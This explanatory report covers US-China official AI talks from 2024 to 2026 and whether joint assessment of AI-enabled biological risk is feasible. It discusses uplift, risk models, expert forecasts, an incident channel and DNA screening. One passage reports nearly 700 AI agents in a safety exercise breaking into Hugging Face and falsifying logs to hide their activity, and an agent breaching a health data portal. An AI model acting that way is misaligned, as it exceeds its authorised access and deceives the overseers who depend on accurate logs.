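# US-China dialogue on AI safety, and whether shared concern about biological threats can support joint risk assessment

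## What a joint assessment of biological risk from AI would involve

AI systems that answer biology questions help scientists study disease, but they might also help someone make a biological weapon. The United States and China both fear this misuse. They are rivals in AI, but in May 2026 they agreed to hold official talks on its risks (the AI dialogue). In a joint risk assessment, the two countries would produce a single assessment that both accept. They would have to agree first on definitions, then on a chain of estimates, and finally on how much risk is too much. Even experts who have no rivalry to manage already disagree about the estimates.

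### Terms

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release, for instance by putting on protective clothing before handling an infectious sample. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge or tools, such as by locking the sample away and vetting the people who hold the key. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), written for laboratories and national regulators, makes nearly the same distinction. However, its definition of biosecurity also includes loss of material and unauthorised access that happen by accident, so the two terms overlap.

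Dual-use research can be used for both good and harm. In its framework for the life sciences, WHO gives the example of neuroscience research that helps doctors treat Parkinson's disease but may also open ways to manipulate how people think or behave. Such research is hard to list in advance. Many scientists may not recognise that their own work could cause harm, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

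A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a terrorist cell or a lone attacker. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried several times to produce biological weapons and failed. Righetti thinks misuse by states calls for a separate analysis. The separation also matters for diplomacy, because two governments can discuss terrorists as a common threat, whereas assessing state weapons programmes would lead each government to treat the other as a suspect.

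Uplift is the amount by which an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. To measure it safely, researchers can give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory exercise and compare their success rates. One group uses a search engine, and the other uses a search engine and an AI model. The result depends on what counts as "other available help", because a new model may improve success rates a good deal compared with a search engine alone but very little compared with the AI models people can already use.

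Some AI models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Users can retrain their copies to answer questions the original model refused, and the developer cannot take those copies back. A model released in one country is therefore also available to attackers in the other.

In a Track II dialogue, experts from both countries meet but do not speak for their governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Western and Chinese academics at one such dialogue in Venice singled out methods for verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area of joint work.

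### The steps of a risk assessment

A test of a model's capabilities is only one input to a risk assessment. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but do not measure the risk itself. Their method starts with a scenario and ends with an estimate of expected harm. They developed it on cyberattacks and intend it for biological weapons as well. Its logic has five steps.

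The assessors begin by specifying who would attack, what the target would be, and what kind of attack it would be. "Bioterrorism" is too broad a category, because lone attackers and well-funded groups differ in number, skill and the damage they could do. Next, they estimate how many such attackers would try in a given period, and how often each would do so.

The assessors then estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI (the baseline) and with AI. Past cases offer some guidance on the baseline. To estimate the chance with AI, the assessors rely on expert judgement, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or uplift studies like those described above. Both chances are hard to estimate in biology. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named three obstacles: uncertain data, variation between places and environments, and the tacit skill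 that laboratory work requires.

The fourth step is to estimate the harm from a successful attack, in deaths or in money. Multiplication then gives the expected harm, which is an average over many possible futures and no forecast of any one of them:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

In the last step, the assessors compare the result with a threshold. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite this figure as a model for AI. The United States and China would have to choose their own threshold, or at least agree on the units.

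### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of attacker succeeds in 5% of attempts without AI and 7% with it. Two officials could truthfully describe this difference in different ways, one saying that AI makes success 40% more likely and the other that it raises the success rate by 2 percentage points.

Suppose two teams accept both percentages and agree that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. They disagree only about how many attackers there are.

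| Invented figures for ten years | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of success without AI | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of success with AI | 7% | 7% |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Expected deaths without AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths with AI | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths that AI adds | 400 | 4,000 |

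If the two teams had agreed beforehand that AI must not add more than 1,000 expected deaths in ten years, Team A would approve the model and Team B would reject it, even though neither team had made a mistake or concealed anything. If they had written the threshold as a ratio, such as no more than 1.5 times the baseline, both would approve the model, so the form of the threshold can matter as much as its level.

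Ten years without a successful attack would not show which team is right, because the chance of such a decade is 90% on Team A's baseline figures and still 36% on Team B's. History does rule out the highest guesses. A team that assumed 200 attempts would expect ten successes without any AI, so a decade with none would all but refute that assumption. Murray and colleagues likewise argue that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the real-world risk.

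The example also assumes that AI changes only the chance of success, but AI might draw in new attackers too. If Team A expected three attempts with AI instead of two, its total would rise to 2,100 expected deaths, 1,100 above the baseline and over the threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, models nine cyberattack scenarios. In it, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contribute to the added risk. These results are tentative and come from another field, but they suggest that a joint assessment of success rates alone could miss part of the risk.

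### Where real assessors disagree

The number of potential attackers is also disputed. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, asks why there is so little terrorism. He observes that most people do not want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that a potentially large number of malicious but otherwise average people would act if AI gave them the means. Manheim and Amodei could agree on how many attacks have happened, but they differ on how many would-be attackers lack only the skill.

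Righetti's model of attacks by lone individuals and very small groups multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by their chance of success, the share who would try, the chance that an attack escalates into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. He rates the public evidence on the share who would try as weak, notes that experts disagree about it, and adds that national security agencies may hold private data. The total depends heavily on this share, and Washington and Beijing may each base their estimate of it on intelligence they will not show the other.

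His results give a sense of how much such differences matter. He estimates that if AI systems crossed two capability thresholds with no new safeguards in place, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with the median rising from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. Righetti calls the two sets of estimates broadly similar, which is fair given the wide ranges around them. But he equates his increase of 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI defines severe harm. By the same conversion, the reviewers' increase of 6,000 would be only half that level.

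Other surveys show a wider spread. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The question covered both laboratory accidents (biosafety) and attacks (biosecurity), so the 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk of a deliberate attack. Respondents also saw only a loose link between AI's help to novices and the risk of an outbreak. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

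Different assumptions about safeguards can also lead to different estimates. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and suppliers of genetic material had to screen customers and orders. Two teams that agree about attackers could therefore produce estimates that differ threefold because only one expects safeguards to hold. An assessor who expects capable open-weight models to be widely available has less reason to use the lower figure.

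Discussion can narrow such differences. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their respondents again three months later, after showing them one another's forecasts and the result of a real trial, which had found no significant uplift from the models of mid-2025. The range of answers narrowed notably. This is encouraging for joint work, but a narrower range is not necessarily closer to the truth, and these respondents answered as individuals, without a government's position to defend.

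### A ladder of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties share a viewpoint or pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. Proposals for US-China work on biological risk range from very modest coordination to full collaboration, and grouping them into five levels makes it easier to compare how much each requires.

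| Rung | What the two sides do | What each has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared vocabulary | Agree on what terms such as "uplift" and "AI incident" mean | Nothing secret |
| 2. Exchange of methods | Explain how they test models and estimate risk | Procedures, without sensitive test questions or results |
| 3. Parallel assessment | Assess the same risk separately, then exchange methods or results | Methods or conclusions, with as much of the reasoning as each side chooses |
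| 4. Common tests | Run the same tests on AI models | The content of the tests, and possibly access to models |
| 5. One joint report | Produce a single assessment that both accept | Enough evidence to persuade the other side |

Part of a shared vocabulary already exists in the glossary of WHO's laboratory guidance. An official of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sat on the guidance's editorial committee, a scientist from China's equivalent agency contributed to it, and people from Tianjin University and the US government reviewed it. The US Department of Defense helped fund it. This doesn't commit either government to using the glossary in talks about AI, but negotiators could start from it. They would also need to agree on terms specific to AI. Bucknall and colleagues recommend work on a common definition of an "AI incident". The incident channel, through which each government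 would warn the other of a serious AI incident, could hardly work without one.

Exchanging methods is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call shared protocols, which they consider one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in. Participants write down what both sides already know, so they do not have to disclose secrets or give anyone access to their systems. The exchange still has to avoid the details of national security practice. It also carries a political risk, because states and companies have used international standard-setting to advance their own interests.

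Parallel assessment resembles, on a larger scale, how Murray and colleagues collect expert judgements. Each expert first estimates alone, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. Two governments could do the same if they first agreed on the scenario, the period and the baseline. If Team A and Team B exchanged only their totals of 400 and 4,000 added deaths, neither would know why the figures differed. Exchanging their inputs as well would show them that the whole gap came from the number of attackers each had assumed, and neither would have to disclose the intelligence behind its number.

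The precedents for joint testing come from governments on friendlier terms than the United States and China. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on protocols, because tests of biological capability can involve sensitive security information and joint exercises may require privileged access to the models.

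The top rung has one partial precedent that includes both countries. The United States and China were among the thirty countries that took part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. Bucknall and colleagues class it with literature reviews, which can reveal fewer secrets than a common test. The ladder ranks proposals by how much the two sides must do and accept together, but the risk to secrets does not rise steadily from rung to rung. A joint report on the published evidence might therefore be possible before common tests are. A joint report that estimated the number of attackers would require both governments to accept a figure that neither may be willing to explain.

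## The official AI talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two known formal sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. They have agreed to keep talking and to set up an incident channel. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing AI models. The two governments' published statements about the dialogue don't mention biological weapons or a joint risk assessment, but they are general enough to allow for both.

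### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks began under President Joe Biden. On 26 April 2024, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to hold them, according to *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*, an article in the Chinese-language *World Journal* (世界新聞網). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May.

*陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行*, an article in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* (工商時報), gives the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the Geneva meeting. Yang Tao, who headed the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the session with two American technology officials, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. China also sent people from its science, economic planning, internet, industry and central foreign affairs bodies, while the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Neither list includes a health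 ministry or a disease-control agency, so the officials best placed to judge a biological threat probably did not attend.

Each delegation explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The Chinese side argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and it protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides recognised that AI brought opportunities as well as risks. They reaffirmed what Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in San Francisco, but the account records no new commitment.

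Biden and Xi reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Both governments had therefore put the same promise in writing, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it was unclear whether more talks would follow.

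The officials who met in Geneva held no second round. The change of administration in January 2025 can explain only part of this gap, because eight months had already passed without another meeting when Donald Trump took office. Trump and Xi still listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation when they met in Busan in 2025, according to the *World Journal* article. But little came of this until the spring of 2026.

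### What revived the talks

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a powerful new model, Claude Mythos, to the public because it feared hackers would exploit it. During Trump's visit to Beijing the following month, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported his remark and described Mythos as the model that had drawn attention to the threat of AI-assisted hacking.

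In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also links the talks to cyberattacks. He expected Google and OpenAI to make similar "step function" gains, meaning sudden jumps in ability. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software. Bessent didn't think the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI. On his account, Washington wanted to talk because of Mythos and was comfortable doing so because the US was ahead.

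Beijing explained its interest differently. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and said that two major AI powers should promote the technology's development and governance together. His statement, published in the state-owned newspaper Global Times' article *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*, does not mention Mythos or hacking. The claim that Mythos revived the talks therefore rests mainly on the timing and on what American officials said.

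A second event came in July, after the two presidents had agreed to talk. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Voice of America, a US state-funded broadcaster, cites both cases as examples of the danger an incident channel might address.

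Accidents of this kind could be dangerous between rivals because the victim might mistake them for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

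The July break-in probably influenced what the two sides discussed afterward, though it came too late to have caused the May agreement. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that by early September the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. The incident channel was one result of the summit later that month.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

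After the Beijing summit, officials had a date to work towards, because Trump was to receive Xi in Washington in the autumn, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 17 May. China said little in public about the preparations. When a reporter asked on 7 September whether AI talks would take place that month, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, as reported in *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

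The session took place during a round of trade talks that opened in New York on 20 September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, who lead those talks for their governments, agreed to establish an AI dialogue under the same arrangement. They also held its first session and discussed the risks and benefits of AI, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the economic and trade consultations as a whole, rather than the AI session alone, as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Commerce Ministry did not say which risks the two men discussed or which agencies took part.

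The leaders of this arrangement are far more senior than those in Geneva. A vice-premier and a cabinet secretary can commit their governments to more than a department head can. But unlike the Geneva leaders, they are economic officials who must also settle tariffs and investment, so a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

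Because of the change, sources also count the meetings differently. China's Foreign Ministry called the Geneva session the first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Commerce Ministry then called the New York session the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak, refers to "inaugural talks" planned for November. That description is hard to reconcile with the White House's promise of a "next exchange", which implies an earlier one.

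Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Their governments published separate accounts of the results, which match closely on AI except for the name. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes the White House text, and AFP's article in The Straits Times quotes the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
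| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The dispute over the name began with Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied this. The Foreign Ministry said it attached importance to the American position and suggested that all parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus as the technology developed. In effect, China accepted Washington's use of the term but kept saying "AI" itself.

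The two texts probably mean the same thing, because American officials use "SI" for AI in general. The difference could still cause trouble if anyone took the American term literally. In most writing on AI, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. A channel for incidents involving such systems would have nothing to cover yet, whereas one for AI incidents could have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Negotiators who wanted to write a shared definition of an incident would still have to agree on which term to use.

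Neither government presented the summit as the start of broader technical cooperation. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Guo told reporters on 28 September that the dialogue was an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated the call China had made in Geneva two years earlier for the UN to have the central role in governing AI.

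### The incident channel

The two governments agreed in September to establish the channel, but they have not shown that it works. Bessent said on 10 November that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments have not published a definition of "incident" either. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager whom AFP consulted, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

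Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree, he said, on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need technical staff, either in their existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

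Suppose that an American company's AI agent accidentally enters the network of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice the intrusion, identify the agent as its own and tell the US government. American officials then have to decide whether the case meets the threshold, and a technical team has to send a warning that its Chinese counterpart can understand and act on. If the company misses the intrusion or has no duty to report it, no warning is sent, however good the connection between the two governments is.

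The specialists VOA interviewed also disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo sees a likely trigger in an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in caught before it did any damage would therefore meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

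Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Of these proposals, only her second category would clearly cover a biological attack. It would also be harder to handle, because a government that reports a planned attack may have to reveal how its police or intelligence services learned of it, rather than admit a mistake by one of its companies, as it would when reporting an accident. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

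### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent went further than the September texts in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. He described the dialogue as protection against shared risks and misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

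Bessent's sentence about testing is the most useful official statement so far for anyone who hopes for joint risk assessment. In September the two governments had promised only to exchange views, which they could do without explaining their testing methods. But Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and China had not announced the same plan in its September statements. Three days after the speech, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for more dialogue and cooperation on science, technology and AI. He also objected to treating too many matters as questions of security or politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's national radio. His remarks were friendly to the talks but did not mention testing.

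Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The American and Chinese accounts of their discussion of AI differ in scope. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

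Bessent's description leaves the scope of the agreement uncertain. The words just quoted cover any military decision, but in the same answer, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose one target by itself might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. The governments have not explained which operations count as major or how either side would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

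The Shenzhen agreement did not appear in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is broader than the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it has a weaker basis. In Lima, each government stated in writing that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Shenzhen agreement rests on a television interview by one side and a more general sentence from China about human control.

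Trump's remarks show how little he and Xi had settled. He said that both of them were very interested in the technology and saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said they had not discussed definitions. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported the exchange in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

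After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports this remark alongside Trump's condition that regulation must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he wants to agree a few rules directly with Beijing but doesn't want an international body to set any. He would still disagree with China, which wants the UN to have the central role.

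### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen conversation was the "next exchange" that the White House had promised to hold by November. The Korea Times wrote in September that the phrase appeared to refer to the presidents' meeting, and VOA expected the next round around or during the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site udn (聯合新聞網), instead reports that the two governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and that their teams had been discussing its agenda and participants online and in person. Whether that session took place remains unconfirmed.

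Trade talks have moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed to create in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group was due to meet for the first time soon afterwards (Ng, 2026, reporting from the summit in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip export controls, and that early results there might build trust. He may well be right, but this also suggests that AI could be delayed while the two sides deal with easier issues in the same talks.

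Trump and Xi expect to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reports of the plan mention no AI agenda, but the meeting would give officials a deadline for something small, such as a list of contacts for the incident channel or a definition of the incidents it covers.

### Whether biology is on the agenda

News reports about the talks often mention biological weapons, but usually in the words of journalists or analysts. In its report on the Beijing summit, AFP wrote that analysts had named AI-designed bioweapons beforehand as a concern that Trump and Xi shared. In its preview of the Shenzhen meeting, AFP itself listed help with building bioweapons among the AI risks of "shared concern". In the passages AFP quotes from their September statements, the two governments refer only to "risks and benefits". The Chinese account of the Geneva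 talks refers just as generally to the risks of AI technology.

The best evidence that an official has named biology is a report that Yeni Safak published after the Washington summit. The newspaper paraphrases Bessent as saying that future discussions could deal with uncontrollable AI agents and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, but it does not give the date or place of his remarks. In his quoted remarks about the talks in May and November, he mentioned non-state actors, testing and human judgment, but not biology. He may have named biological weapons on another occasion, or a reporter may have added an example that seemed obvious. Without a transcript, the claim that he put biological weapons on the agenda is weak.

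Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it describes only what future talks "could" address. The protocols it mentions are plans for responding once a critical threat appears. Two governments can agree on whom to call about a suspected plot without agreeing on how likely such plots are or how much AI adds to the danger.

Biology could still enter the dialogue without a new agreement between the presidents. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include biology, and Bessent's concern in May about non-state actors applies to a terrorist with a pathogen as well as to a hacker. Under his proposed exchange of testing practices, an official explaining how a model is tested before release could include tests of biological knowledge. In each case, one side would have to raise the subject and the other would have to agree to discuss it.

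Besides a willing official, the incident channel would need a rule requiring whichever government discovers a plot to warn the other, regardless of who built the model. For example, American police might arrest a group that has used a Chinese open-weight model to plan a biological attack. If each country had to warn only of incidents involving its own models, the duty would fall on Beijing, which would not know about the arrest. The model's developer might not know either, since it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Washington would hold the evidence, and China might need it urgently if the group had members or suppliers there.

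## The view that biological risk is the best place to start

Specialists in both countries support raising biology in the AI dialogue, and some think it should come first. They argue that the two governments want the same outcome, because neither gains if a terrorist obtains a pathogen, and an outbreak that starts in one country can soon reach the other. Xi also doesn't want another COVID-19 to come out of China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

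In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith applies this reasoning to open-weight models, whose misuse could harm any state. He accepts that some governments may run biological weapons programmes, but thinks that no government benefits if these models spread unchecked.

Supporters also see biology as a subject that officials can discuss in technical terms. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, contrasts it with censorship and export controls. He expects the two sides never to agree on censorship, and he would leave export controls to the economic talks. Specialists can compare ways of testing a model or screening DNA orders without settling either dispute.

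ChinaTalk adds that cheating matters less here than in arms control. If two countries agree to limit their missiles and one secretly builds more, the other ends up weaker. If both promise to check DNA orders and one fails to, the other is still safer than before. ChinaTalk calls the missile deal "contingent" cooperation because it works only if both sides comply. It calls the DNA checks "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each side takes a step it wants to take anyway and shows the other that it has done so.

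This argument supports safeguards better than it supports a joint risk assessment, because a government that hid a foiled plot or understated what its models could do would distort the estimate both sides had to rely on.

### The NTI-CACDA statement

Supporters can also point to a text that organisations from both countries have signed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) run a Track II dialogue on biosecurity. They held an exchange in 2024 and met online in January 2025. NTI (2025) reported that participants in the January meeting discussed dual-use research, DNA screening, and safeguards for AI in the life sciences. In November 2025, experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations met in Beijing.

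The co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, signed a statement that the two organisations published in February 2026. In CACDA and NTI's *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, they ask the international community to do seven things:

1. Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology.
2. Take part in joint international efforts to assess emerging biological risks, including those that arise where AI meets the life sciences, and work on practical solutions.
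3. Invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical guardrails for AI used in biology.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of orders for DNA and RNA, and of the customers who place them, in line with each country's laws.
5. Support experts in writing joint standards for the oversight of dual-use research, which governments could consult.
6. Develop rules against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Both organisations think nobody should ever create it.
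7. Train the next generation of biosecurity specialists through exchanges, workshops and continuing dialogue.

The second point comes closest to a joint risk assessment, but "joint international efforts" could mean a bilateral study by the United States and China, a panel of dozens of countries like the one behind the interim AI safety report of 2024, or an exchange of separate national assessments. Yassif and Dai did not choose a scenario, a method or a threshold, so people who sign the statement could still disagree about how to estimate the risk and how large it is.

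Its focus on non-state actors probably made agreement easier, because the co-chairs could leave state weapons programmes aside. NTI says it will continue the dialogue with CACDA, so the two organisations could make the second point more specific.

### DNA synthesis screening

Governments have more concrete work under way on mandatory screening than on any of the other six points. Researchers can order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. A company that screens compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous sequence, but that person still has to turn the design into physical material. Screening can therefore catch an order whichever model the customer used, including an altered open-weight one.

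Attackers could get around screening by splitting an order between several companies, using a benchtop synthesizer (a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory), or buying from a supplier that does not screen, perhaps in another country. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and argues that screening therefore belongs in the US-China talks.

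The United States requires screening only where federal research money is involved. The Biden administration issued a framework in April 2024, and Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it in May 2025, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government web page. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

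NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new rules require anyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run a job without authorisation from an approved screener, except for limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

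The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and a later president could change it. Congress could close the gap with legislation. In January 2026, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write screening regulations. The House of Representatives has its own bill, but Congress had passed neither when NTI wrote about the policy on 12 November.

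Leaders of the American AI industry support a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who backed the *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* in June 2026. The letter also calls for companies to keep records, so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that screening missed.

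According to ChinaTalk, China had no mandatory national screening system as of September 2026, though parts of its Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement. Two large companies with Chinese links, BGI and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) describes work on screening tools at Tianjin University and a survey of China's DNA synthesis industry.

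Zhang put the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about 13% of the worldwide total of 7.16 billion. If China has a third of the providers but such a small share of the market, many of its providers may be small. This is only a guess, since the two figures measure different things, but it matters because only the large companies are known to screen.

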